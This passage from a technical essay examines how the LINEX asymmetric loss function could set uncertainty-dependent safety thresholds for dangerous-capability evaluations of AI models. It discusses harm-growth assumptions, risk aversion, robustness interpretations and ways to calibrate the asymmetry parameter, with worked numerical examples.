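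The formula needs three qualifications. First, μ_T must be a best guess, not a value that someone has already lowered for safety.

Second, the uncertainties may not be independent. Evaluators might place both the model and the threshold on the scale using the same tasks, and misjudge how hard those tasks are. Both positions would then be wrong in the same direction, and part of the error would cancel. With jointly normal uncertainties, the margin depends on the variance of the difference θ − T. If both standard deviations are 10 and the correlation is 0.5, this variance is 100, so the margin is 10 points instead of 20.

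Third, the extra margin applies only to uncertainty about harm. A developer that is unsure what the safeguards will cost should use their expected cost as K. This gives a threshold slightly above the mean of T, because T depends on the logarithm of K, and a high cost raises the average cost more than an equally low cost on the log scale reduces it.

### What the rule implies for testing

The alert threshold depends on the precision of the evaluation, so two models with the same posterior mean can be treated differently. In the running example, both models have a posterior mean of 50, but only the less precisely measured one needs safeguards. Its expected harm is about 4.5 times as high, which justifies the difference even if a developer finds it unfair.

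That developer could also run more trials. Suppose the trials reduce the standard deviation from 10 to 5, which raises the alert threshold from 50 to 57.5 when T is exactly 60. The posterior mean will probably move too. Before the trials, the evaluators' uncertainty about the new mean has a variance of 100 − 25 = 75, or a standard deviation of about 8.7. The new mean has a 19% chance of reaching 57.5, in which case the model will still need safeguards. Otherwise, the developer can release it without them.

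Cressie describes how to judge whether such data are worth collecting by calculating their value of information, which compares the expected result with and without them. Without further trials, either action has an expected cost of K. With the trials, the developer pays for safeguards 19% of the time and accepts the remaining expected harm otherwise. Its expected cost falls to about 0.39K, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.61K for the trials.

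The trials help the developer find out when safeguards are necessary, which is valuable even if testing delays the release a little. They do not make the model safer. The expected harm from releasing it without safeguards, averaged over the trials' possible results, is the same as it was before them.

Some uncertainty is harder to reduce. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

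### Should the threshold be fixed in advance?

Laboratories have long had to decide whether a product meets a specification when their measurements are uncertain. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, shows why precision matters with an example in its guide *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024). A product meets the specification if its true value lies between −1 and 1, and the laboratory measures 0.5. The probability that the product meets the specification is practically 100% if the standard uncertainty is 0.1, but 37% if it is 2 and 8% if it is 10. A rule based only on the measured value would pass the product in all three cases, and UKAS considers such a rule technically worthless at best.

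A fixed score threshold can also reward poor testing. Suppose a model's true capability is 65, and the developer adds safeguards only if the score reaches 57.5. If the score has a standard deviation of 5, the model goes without safeguards 7% of the time. A noisier test with a standard deviation of 10 raises this to 23%. LINEX would lower the threshold for the noisier test to 50, which brings the chance back to 7%.

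Measurement standards already include limits that depend on measurement uncertainty. JCGM describes guard bands, which are ranges just inside a specification limit where a product fails even though its measured value is within the limit. A guard band is commonly two standard deviations wide, so it doubles when the uncertainty doubles, whereas the LINEX margin would quadruple.

The main objection is that people should know the threshold before they see the results. Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should agree on it while designing the evaluation, because disputes are much more damaging at the final assessment. The guide *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for risk thresholds specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, values predefined criteria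 in the EU code because they keep developers from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release.

Under LINEX, evaluators could agree on T and still disagree about σ. Suppose the posterior mean is 55. A team that believes the standard deviation is 5 would calculate an alert threshold of 57.5 and release the model, while a team that believes it is 8 would calculate 53.6 and require safeguards. Outsiders can compare a score with a published number, but they may have no way to check a developer's estimate of its own uncertainty, so a developer eager to release could understate σ.

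The developer can partly answer this objection by publishing the formula, T, a and the procedure for calculating σ before testing. The alert threshold would still move, but the developer could not move it at will. Current practice can be looser. Google may adjust its alert thresholds if faster progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the policy's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

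Laboratories can also combine a fixed limit with a minimum level of precision. In an example from UKAS, a product can pass or fail a pressure limit only if the measurement is precise enough; otherwise, the laboratory tests again. A developer could similarly publish an alert threshold of 57.5 and accept only evaluations with a standard deviation of 5 or less. For a very precise evaluation with a standard deviation of 2, the LINEX alert threshold would be 59.6, so the two rules would give different results only for models scoring between 57.5 and 59.6.

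The fixed rule is easier to audit, and its simplicity does little harm when most evaluations are about equally precise. It works less well for models that are obviously weak. If a crude test gives a posterior mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the LINEX estimate is 30, far below T, but the fixed rule would still require a better test. The fixed rule also needs a default for models that nobody can measure precisely enough. In 2024, Google DeepMind's first safety framework allowed for pausing deployment or running more precise evaluations if a model reached an evaluation threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. Anthropic has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

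A LINEX threshold could be as predictable as a fixed one if someone other than the developer calculated σ, or at least approved the procedure in advance. The EU code already requires developers to describe their safety margins in the reports they submit to the European AI Office. If the reports included a and σ, the office could recalculate the alert threshold and ask why either number had changed since the previous model.

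## What the exponential penalty assumes about harm

Anyone who uses LINEX for dangerous capabilities accepts four claims:

1. Each extra point of capability multiplies harm by the same factor, e^a.
2. The cost of an overestimate grows in proportion to its size.
3. Only the size and direction of an error matter, not whether it crosses the capability threshold.
4. Averaging over the posterior is the right way to treat a possible catastrophe.

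A developer that only applies the two-action rule, comparing d* with T, needs just the claims about exponential harm and averaging.

### Does each point of capability multiply harm?

If a is 0.2, each extra point raises harm by about 22%. Harm then doubles every 3.5 points and grows tenfold every 11.5. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a published model to test this against. For each kind of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, they calculate

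expected annual harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. With N and h fixed, harm is linear in P. Raising P from 10% to 20% adds as much harm as raising it from 50% to 60%.

If capability were measured as the percentage of attacks a model completes, harm would increase linearly with capability. Expected harm would then depend only on the posterior mean, so a developer comparing it with the cost of safeguards would have no reason to add the safety margin that LINEX produces.

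On most ability scales, such as chess ratings, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. When success is unlikely, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the probability also grows almost exponentially. Whether harm grows linearly or exponentially with capability therefore depends partly on which capability scale evaluators choose.

Most serious attacks also require several steps. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on success in the earlier ones:

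P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

They do not specify how each probability depends on a capability score. Suppose it follows the logistic curve common in educational testing, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s(θ − δ))), where δ is the capability at which the step succeeds half the time and s is the steepness. Differentiating the logarithm of P gives its growth rate:

s[(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_k)].

This rate corresponds to the LINEX parameter a, but it falls as the steps become easier. The table shows an attack with four equally hard steps, where s = 0.1 and δ = 60.

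| True capability θ | Success at each step | Success of the whole attack | Growth in harm per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10% | 0.01% | about 43% |
| 60 | 50% | 6.25% | about 22% |
| 82 | 90% | 66% | about 4% |

At a capability of 60, the growth rate is exactly 0.2. An exponential with that rate makes harm 81 times as high at 82 as at 60, while the chain of steps makes it only 10.5 times as high. The exponential overstates harm everywhere except at 60, including at 38, because the chain's growth rate declines steadily as capability rises. A developer who matches *a* to the growth rate at the threshold would therefore err towards caution.

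That reassurance no longer holds if growth speeds up. In biology, Anterola and colleagues expect AI to help most with information, while physical work and hands-on skill remain the main obstacles. Even extensive help with planning barely raises the chance of a complete attack if another necessary step almost always fails. Harm would stay nearly flat as capability rose, then climb once AI tools and automated laboratories made the hard step easier. Anterola and colleagues report that these obstacles are already eroding. A value of *a* estimated from the flat stretch would be far too low for the climb.

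The growth of total harm can also accelerate when different kinds of attack grow at different rates. In an illustrative calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the additional harm from public access at $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and ordinary malware. If, purely for illustration, this part grew by 2% per point and the rest by 22%, total harm would at first grow by about 7% per point. After 30 points it would be about 110 times as large, compared with about 8 times if growth had stayed at the initial rate.

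Expert judgments provide another test. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the damage. Human experts estimated how these factors would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, but only for ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight kinds.

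All four factors contributed to the increase in harm across the scenarios, which is perhaps the best argument for an exponential. If one extra point of capability raises each factor by 5%, harm rises by 1.05⁴ − 1, or 21.6%, almost the same as when a = 0.2. But this argument assumes that each factor grows by a constant percentage per point. If each point instead adds 5% of the factor's original value, 40 points triple every factor and multiply harm by 81, compared with about 2,500 under compound growth.

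The estimates do not follow a single curve. The human experts' estimates rose with task difficulty, but more steeply on one benchmark than on the other. The simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks and expected attackers to become much more capable once AI overcame them. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI of late 2025 would reduce harm, because they expected the tools to hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that this decrease comes partly from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

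Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which show how suddenly complete attacks can appear. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 22 and finished twice, while Mythos Preview also averaged 22 but finished six times. The samples are small, and newer models have overtaken these. Still, a score based on the average number of steps would rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview equally, although Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often.

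A single score can also miss combinations of abilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that one capability may raise little concern by itself but much more alongside another. The risk models make steep growth in harm plausible over part of the range, but they give no reason to expect the same growth factor everywhere.

### Harm has a ceiling

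An exponential has no upper limit. With a = 0.2, a capability 40 points above the threshold multiplies harm by e⁸, or nearly 3,000. Suppose a model at the threshold would add $1 billion a year in cyber harm, a benchmark that Anterola and colleagues use. A model 40 points higher would add almost $3 trillion, about six times the $500 billion they take as the current annual harm from cybercrime worldwide. AI could raise that total, but an attack cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, and attackers would eventually run out of valuable targets.

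A defender of LINEX can reply that the exponential only has to be accurate for the capabilities that matter to the decision. With a normal posterior, contributions to expected harm follow a normal curve centred on μ + aσ², with the same standard deviation as the posterior. In the second evaluation of the running example, μ is 50 and σ is 10, so the curve is centred on 70. The exponential therefore has to hold roughly between 50 and 90, which is two standard deviations either side of the centre.

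If harm stops growing at a capability of 80, where it is about 55 times the cost of safeguards K, expected harm for the second evaluation falls from K to about 0.92K. This is equivalent to lowering the LINEX estimate by less than half a point. The ceiling changes the decision only because expected harm in this example exactly equals K without it.

The reply fails when uncertainty is much greater. If σ is 20, the LINEX estimate is 90 and expected harm without a ceiling is about 403K. With the ceiling, expected harm is about 6K, the same as for a capability known to be 69. The safeguards are still worthwhile because 69 is above T. However, 21 points of the estimate come from harms that the ceiling rules out, and they would lead a developer with a higher threshold of 80 to impose needless safeguards.

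### Do overestimates cost in proportion to their size?

The costs of safeguards tend to rise in steps. An evacuation costs about the same whether the flood forecast was one metre or two metres too high. Likewise, overestimating an AI model's capability does no harm if the developer would have released the model the same way anyway.

When an overestimate does change the decision, the loss can be large. Anterola and colleagues compare several forms of release, including internal use, access for vetted customers, public access over the internet, and open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Their illustrative figures imply that keeping the additional harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A small overestimate that triggered such a restriction could cut off nearly all legitimate users.

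The linear term can still describe the average cost of many such jumps. Suppose stricter safeguards begin every 20 points, and each new level adds the same cost. If a model's true capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between two thresholds, a five-point overestimate pushes it into the next level a quarter of the time, and a ten-point overestimate does so half the time. The expected cost is therefore proportional to the error. This argument is much weaker if there is only one threshold or if the levels differ greatly in cost.

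LINEX also lacks a separate parameter for the losses caused by caution. The slope of its linear term is ab, so a affects the penalty for overestimation as well as how quickly harm grows. That is a problem when a model has large defensive benefits. Anterola and colleagues set those benefits to zero in their main calculation. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the additional low-skill crime, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year, so withholding a useful model from defenders could cause considerable harm.

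Doubling the linear term to fix this would mean that the loss is no longer lowest when the estimate is correct. With a = 0.2, evaluators who knew the true capability would minimize the loss by reporting it 3.5 points too low. A developer can instead include the lost benefits in K, the cost of safeguards. Doubling K raises T by the same 3.5 points without distorting the capability estimate.

### Does it matter which side of the threshold an error is on?

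LINEX gives every underestimate of the same size the same loss. Consider three errors with a = 0.2, b = 1 and a threshold of 60:

| True capability θ | Declared capability d | LINEX loss | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 49.6 | None |
| 61 | 59 | 0.09 | Missing |
| 75 | 55 | 49.6 | Missing |

If d is used only to decide whether to apply safeguards, the error at a capability of 30 has no effect. Yet its loss is the same as that of the error at 75, which leaves a dangerous model without safeguards, and about 540 times that of the error at 61. The low loss at 61 is easier to defend, since the harm from a model barely over the threshold only slightly outweighs the burden of the safeguards.

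One answer is that an estimate may be compared with more than one threshold. A developer's published number could inform decisions about security, monitoring and access, and regulators or customers could apply their own limits, so an error at 30 might matter to someone. If nobody knows in advance where all the thresholds will be, a loss that depends only on the size of the error is a reasonable compromise.

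When the threshold is known, evaluators could give some errors more weight. Cressie describes losses of the form w(θ)L(d, θ), in which the weight w depends on the truth, and suggests letting it depend on the threshold. Such a weight has the same effect as multiplying the posterior by w and rescaling it. The LINEX estimate becomes

d_w = (1/a) log(E[w(θ) exp(aθ)] / E[w(θ)]).

Suppose that, in the earlier example with three possible capabilities, errors about models below the threshold get a tenth of the weight. This has the same effect as changing the probabilities of 40, 50 and 75 from 50%, 30% and 20% to 18%, 11% and 71%. The estimate rises from 67 to 73, because the evaluators now care mostly about being right if the model is dangerous.

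A serious side effect of this repair is that w also reduces the penalty for imposing needless safeguards on a harmless model that looks dangerous. In the running example's first evaluation, μ is 50, σ is 5 and the chance of reaching the threshold is only 2%. With a weight of one tenth below the threshold, the estimate is 56. With a weight of one hundredth, it is about 61, so the developer would have to add safeguards even though the expected harm is only 0.22K. With a weight of zero, the estimate would reach T for every model that had any chance of being dangerous.

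A better fix is to make the loss depend on both the true value and the decision. For a single threshold and exponential harm, this gives the same two-action rule, which compares the ordinary d* with T. The objection therefore counts against LINEX as a description of the loss from an incorrect estimate, but it does not change the decision rule.

### Is an average the right way to treat catastrophe?

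Under the two-action rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 1,000K counts the same as a certain harm of K. This is easiest to accept when losses are modest and a developer faces many similar decisions, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel. After a catastrophe, there may be no later decisions in which to make up for the loss. The people harmed also gain nothing from the policy being worthwhile on average.

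One alternative is to minimise the largest possible loss. Cressie rejects this approach because it ignores how probable each outcome is. With the three possible capabilities above, it gives an estimate of about 65, slightly less cautious than the LINEX estimate of 67. If further tests reduced the probability of a capability of 75 from 20% to 0.1%, the LINEX estimate would fall to about 47.5, but the alternative would stay at about 65. With a normal posterior, which has no highest possible capability, the alternative gives no finite estimate.

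Evaluators can instead keep the average but give extra weight to large harms. Suppose they score how bad each outcome is by raising the harm or the cost of the safeguards to the power 1.5. A harm of 100K then counts as 1,000 times as bad as a cost of K. Since harm grows as exp(aθ), its badness grows as exp(1.5aθ), so the LINEX formula still applies with a replaced by 1.5a. In the running example, a rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the second evaluation's margin rises from 10 to 15 points, while T stays the same.

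The method breaks down if it assumes too much aversion to harm. If badness grows exponentially with dollars of harm, and harm grows exponentially with capability, the average badness is infinite for any normal posterior. The developer would then have to pay any price for safeguards on every model, however weak. A ceiling on harm would avoid this result, but the answer would depend heavily on where the evaluators set it.

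Averaging also makes the estimate depend on the improbable capabilities that evaluators know least about. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) show in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* that estimates of the same kind of exponential average from a sample of observed losses are too low on average. The sample can easily miss rare large losses, which matter most when the exponential is steep. An insurer that relied on such an estimate would charge too little for its policies.

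### The LINEX estimate as risk aversion

Insurers and economists use the same formula as LINEX to describe attitudes to risk. The entropic risk measure of an uncertain loss X is

(1/α) log E[exp(αX)],

where α is positive. As Sadana and colleagues explain, it is the certain loss that someone with constant absolute risk aversion would consider just as bad as the uncertain one. For an insurer with this attitude, it is also the lowest acceptable premium for taking on the whole loss. Replacing X with capability θ and α with a gives the LINEX estimate d*.

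Absolute risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble of a given size. For a utility function u(x), it is −u″(x)/u′(x). When u(x) = −exp(−αx), it equals α at every x. Under the exponential penalty with a = 0.2, an even chance of a capability of 50 or 60 is as bad as a certain capability of 57.2, and an even chance of 80 or 90 is as bad as a certain 87.2. Both certain values are 2.2 points above the average of the gamble.

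Suppose evaluators make a cautious estimate by averaging some function of capability and then converting the average back to a capability. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) reports that, of the estimates built this way, only those using the exponential or the plain average rise by exactly five points whenever every possible capability rises by five.

Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derives a similar result in decision theory. Adding a constant k to every outcome must not change which of two gambles is better. A function φ that satisfies this for every k must have the form

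φ(x + k) = α(k)φ(x) + β(k),

where α(k) and β(k) depend only on k. Under the conditions of the proof, only linear and exponential functions do.

An evaluator who wants a margin that is derived from expected harm and is the same at every level of capability therefore has little choice but to use an exponential penalty. But the case for a constant margin is open to challenge. If harm approaches a ceiling, uncertainty about an already very capable model should matter less, so the margin should shrink.

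This reading also changes the meaning of *a*. In the two-action rule, the developer is neutral about harm, and *a* is the rate at which harm grows with capability. Here the loss is measured in points of capability, and *a* describes an attitude to uncertainty about them. A developer therefore couldn't use a survey of how much people dislike risk to estimate how quickly cyberattacks become more damaging, even though both quantities go into the same formula.

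### The LINEX estimate as distrust of the posterior

The formula has another reading that speaks to the worry about relying on an average. Let P be the evaluators' posterior and Q any alternative distribution over the true capability. Relative entropy measures how far Q departs from P. When there are finitely many possible capabilities, with probabilities pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

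It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The LINEX estimate is then

d* = max over Q of {E_Q[θ] − (1/a) D(Q‖P)},

where E_Q[θ] is the expected capability under Q. In words, d* is the worst expected capability over all alternatives, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the posterior. Statisticians call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states a version that also covers unbounded distributions such as the normal, provided that the exponential average is finite. The same formula already appears in research on AI alignment: *DARC* (2026), which deals with choosing a language model's responses when people disagree about them, uses it to penalize uncertain rewards.

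*Risk and Model Uncertainty*, from the economics teaching site QuantEcon, describes the calculation as a contest with an "evil alter ego" who distorts the probabilities but incurs a penalty for each distortion. The table shows four of the alter ego's options in the three-capability example with a = 0.2.

| Probabilities of 40, 50 and 75 | Expected capability | Penalty | Expected capability minus penalty |
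|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% (the posterior) | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50.00 |
| 25%, 15%, 60% | 62.50 | 1.91 | 60.59 |
| 0.2%, 1.0%, 98.8% | 74.67 | 7.66 | 67.01 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 75.00 | 8.05 | 66.95 |

The third option is the worst case, and it gives the LINEX estimate of 67. Its probabilities are proportional to pᵢ exp(aθᵢ), so each one is also that capability level's share of the exponential average. Moving the remaining 1.2% of probability to 75 would raise the expected capability by a third of a point but increase the penalty by slightly more.

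With a normal posterior, the worst case is another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + aσ². Subtracting the penalty of aσ²/2 leaves the familiar μ + aσ²/2. For the second evaluation, the evaluators imagine the mean might be 70 instead of 50, then subtract a ten-point penalty to get 60.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this approach for decision-makers who have a best guess about the probabilities but do not fully trust it. Strzalecki interprets the multiplier on relative entropy, here 1/a, as a measure of that trust. A larger a reduces the penalty for departing from the posterior, so the estimate moves further from the mean.

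The evaluators can therefore use LINEX without fully trusting their posterior. But Strzalecki's results imply that risk aversion and distrust of the posterior lead to the same choices among uncertain capabilities, so an auditor cannot tell from those choices which one motivated the developer. And if the developer has already set *a* to match the growth of harm, the margin contains no additional allowance for a mistaken posterior. To add one, the developer would have to justify a larger *a* or widen the posterior.

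The worst case also omits any capability that P rules out, because relative entropy becomes infinite if Q gives that capability any probability. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a related risk measure. If the evaluators had considered only capabilities of 40 and 50, and not 75, no value of a could have raised the estimate above 50.

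## Choosing the asymmetry parameter and the scale of measurement

Setting a to 0.2 makes the arithmetic easy, but a developer would have to justify that value. The developer could derive a from the way harm grows, ask an expert how bad various mistakes would be, or work backwards from a percentile of the posterior that seems cautious enough. Only the first method produces a value with the meaning that the rule for choosing safeguards requires. Whichever method the developer uses, the value has no meaning until someone fixes the scale on which evaluators measure capability.

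### Deriving a from the growth of harm

If harm grows by a factor g over n points of capability, then

a = log(g)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose security experts compare two models that are ten points apart and expect the stronger one to cause five times as much harm. Then a is log(5)/10, or 0.16. In the running example, the second evaluation has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so its margin is 8 points and its LINEX estimate is 58, just below the threshold of 60. If the experts had said ten times as much harm, a would be 0.23 and the estimate 61.5, and the model would need safeguards. The decision changes at a factor of about 7.4.

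The experts only have to estimate the ratio of the harms the two models would cause, not the size of either. If they misjudge the number of potential attackers by the same proportion for both models, the error cancels. This makes *a* somewhat easier to estimate than the harm itself, though a model of expected harm built from attempts, success rates and damage could supply both. The experts should compare capabilities near those that contribute most to expected harm. With an *a* of 0.2, these are around 70 in the second evaluation, so comparing 60 with 80 is more useful than comparing 20 with 40.

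Experts will disagree, and the developer should average the expected harms implied by their values of a, rather than the values themselves. Suppose half the panel says five times and the other half says ten, and everyone agrees that harm at the threshold equals K, the cost of safeguards. The average a is 0.196, which puts the expected harm of the second model at 0.96K, so the developer would release it without safeguards. But expected harm is 0.73K if the first group is right and 1.42K if the second is. The average of these is 1.07K, so the safeguards are worth their cost. Averaging the harms gives a higher figure because the steeper harm curve raises the estimate by more than the shallower one lowers it.

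### Asking an expert about mistakes

Cain and Janssen worked with one real estate agent to develop a loss function for estimates of what owners' houses would sell for. The owner may lose money on the sale if the estimate is too low, while an estimate that is too high may keep the house on the market for months and, in a bad case, lead the owner to sue for negligence. The agent described the typical loss for a series of hypothetical errors, and Cain and Janssen fitted three curves to the answers.

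They then predicted prices by combining a regression on 133 houses sold in one year with the agent's own expectations about what makes a house valuable, and assumed the uncertainty was normally distributed. The table shows how far each loss moved the prediction for a typical house and for a more unusual one. The adjustments are negative because the agent considered overestimates worse than underestimates.

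| Loss fitted to the agent's answers | Asymmetry | Typical house, predicted at $111,195 | Unusual house, predicted at $86,876 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Overestimates cost 1.475 times as much | −$2,030 | −$2,122 |
| Quadratic | Overestimates cost 1.441 times as much | −$1,211 | −$1,266 |
| LINEX | a = 0.0000212 per dollar | −$740 | −$808 |

The same person's answers about the same mistakes therefore led to adjustments that differ by a factor of almost three. The agent called all of them plausible, but found the quadratic and LINEX adjustments a little small.

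LINEX gives the smallest adjustment because it is almost symmetric for the errors that are likely to occur. The prediction for the typical house has a standard deviation of about $8,350. For an error of that size, the fitted LINEX loss penalises an overestimate only about an eighth more than an underestimate. It reaches the linear loss's ratio of 1.475 only for errors of about $27,000. If an expert mostly describes large mistakes, the fitted curve may therefore be a poor guide to how the expert weighs ordinary ones.

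The choice hardly mattered in this market. Ignoring the adjustment would have raised the expected loss by about 3% under the linear loss, 2% under the quadratic and 1% under LINEX. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't assume the effect will be so small. The product aσ is 0.18 for the typical house but 2 for the second evaluation in the running example, where leaving out the margin more than triples the expected loss.

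Evaluators can check whether an expert's answers fit LINEX. Suppose a biosecurity expert considers a ten-point underestimate as bad as a 30-point overestimate. LINEX assigns these errors the same loss when a is about 0.215. The evaluators then ask which overestimate would be as bad as a five-point underestimate. With that a, the answer should be about eight points. If the expert says 15, the overestimate is again three times the underestimate, which fits a loss that weights the two directions in a fixed ratio. Fitting LINEX to this second answer alone would double a to 0.43.

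The real estate agent could also draw on experience, since houses sell every week and owners complain when the price was wrong. No biosecurity expert has seen a series of underestimated AI models cause pandemics, so the expert would have to estimate losses from imagination and from the same risk models that could be used to estimate the growth of harm directly. The fitted *a* would also depend on both how fast harm grows and what the expert thinks about needless safeguards.

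### Matching a percentile

Cressie suggests a quicker calibration for flood forecasts. After floods in eastern Australia in February 2022, the head of the country's Insurance Council said that only 3% of the money spent on such disasters typically goes to prevention and planning, while 97% goes to cleaning up. Cressie takes this as a reason to predict a river's crest with the 97th percentile of the posterior. In a normal distribution, that percentile lies 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. The LINEX margin is aσ/2 standard deviations, so setting aσ/2 equal to 1.88 gives

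a = 3.76/σ.

The spending figures are a weak basis for choosing the percentile. They show how governments and insurers divided their money, which partly reflects how little they had spent on prevention beforehand. A town with better levees would have a different split, but underestimating the next flood by a metre might cost it just as much.

The larger problem is that a now depends on σ. The table compares Cressie's calibration with a fixed a of 0.2.

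| Standard deviation σ | Margin with a = 0.2 | Percentile reached | Cressie's a | Growth in harm per point it implies | Margin | Percentile reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 69th | 0.752 | 112% | 9.4 | 97th |
| 10 | 10 | 84th | 0.376 | 46% | 18.8 | 97th |
| 20 | 40 | 98th | 0.188 | 21% | 37.6 | 97th |

With Cressie's a, the estimate is always the 97th percentile of a normal posterior, however precise the evaluation is, so this is the quantile rule written in LINEX notation. The margin grows in proportion to σ, not the variance, which removes the feature that distinguishes LINEX. If the parameter a still described harm, each point of capability would more than double the harm from a precisely measured model but raise the harm from a poorly measured one by only a fifth.

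METR (2026) enlarged its set of software tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, which made its estimates for recent models considerably more precise. Under Cressie's calibration, this added precision would have raised *a*, which is odd because the extra tasks did not change the harm the models might cause.

An evaluator who thinks more easily in percentiles could still use one to set a, then keep that value for every later evaluation. If a typical evaluation has a standard deviation of 10 and the 97th percentile seems right for it, a is 0.376. At a standard deviation of 5, the same a would give a margin of 4.7 points, which reaches only the 83rd percentile. To decide whether that is acceptable, the evaluator would have to consider how fast harm grows, which the percentile was meant to avoid.

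Cressie's derivation also has a numerical weakness. It starts from the exact LINEX estimate and simplifies the margin in two steps, both of which assume that the uncertainty is small:

- first step: (1/a) log(1 + a²σ²/2)
- second step: aσ²/2

At aσ = 3.76, the quantity a²σ²/2 is about 7.1, which isn't small. The first step gives a margin of about 0.56σ, near the 71st percentile, and the second gives 1.88σ, more than three times as large. For a normal posterior the calibration still works, because the second expression is exact. For other posteriors it can miss its target. With the earlier posterior of 40, 50 or 75, σ is about 13.2 and Cressie's a is 0.284. The LINEX estimate is then 69, but the 97th percentile is 75. Cressie notes that knowing more about the posterior, ideally its moment generating function, would improve the calibration.

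The data alone cannot settle the value of a. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* shows that choosing the value with the lowest expected loss fails, because the loss shrinks as a approaches zero and the search always ends near zero, where LINEX is symmetric. The paper instead counts how often, and by how much, predictions fall on either side of the observed values, and looks for a value of a beyond which further asymmetry gains little. For house prices in the 21 counties of New Jersey, this left two candidates, 0.6 and 1.1. Their predictions lay on average at the 85th and 99th percentiles, so the user must still choose between moderate and extreme caution. The method also needs observed values to compare with the predictions, and nobody observes an AI model's true capability.

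### Why the scale matters

Changing the unit of the scale has no effect as long as the parameter a changes with it, as in the earlier conversion from dollars to thousands of dollars. Shifting the zero has no effect either. Nonlinear transformations do have an effect, and evaluators use them routinely, for example when they replace a quantity with its logarithm.

Let Y be a positive raw score and let θ = log Y. Then exp(aθ) is Y^a, and the LINEX estimate on the logarithmic scale is

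d* = (1/a) log E[Y^a].

Converted back to the raw scale, this is (E[Y^a])^(1/a). When a is 1, it is simply E[Y], the ordinary mean of the raw score.

Suppose a raw score is equally likely to be 1 or 16. An evaluator who uses squared error on raw scores reports the mean, 8.5, with no margin for caution. A colleague who works with logarithms starts from an average that corresponds to a raw score of 4, and applying LINEX with an a of 1 raises this to 8.5. The colleague appears to have more than doubled the estimate out of caution, yet both report the same number from the same evidence. Someone who uses squared error on the logarithmic scale reports 4, which a reader who thinks in raw scores might see as reckless.

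The New Jersey study uses both LINEX and the power divergence loss, which suits quantities that cannot be negative and has its own asymmetry parameter, λ. The best estimate under this second loss is (E[Y^(λ+1)])^(1/(λ+1)), which is the LINEX estimate on a logarithmic scale with a = λ + 1. The study's λ values of 22 and 38 therefore correspond to a = 23 and a = 39. On average, the resulting predictions reached about the same percentiles as LINEX predictions on the price scale with a = 0.6 and a = 1.1. Readers therefore need to know the scale before they can use a to tell which of two evaluators was more careful.

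### A worked example: METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time that a skilled person needs to complete it. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A long horizon is not dangerous in itself, but the measure has a natural raw scale, in hours, and people usually plot it on a logarithmic scale.

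*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An estimate from earlier in 2026 shows the effect of scale clearly because its interval is so wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and was testing a model that could already do most of the tasks in the suite.

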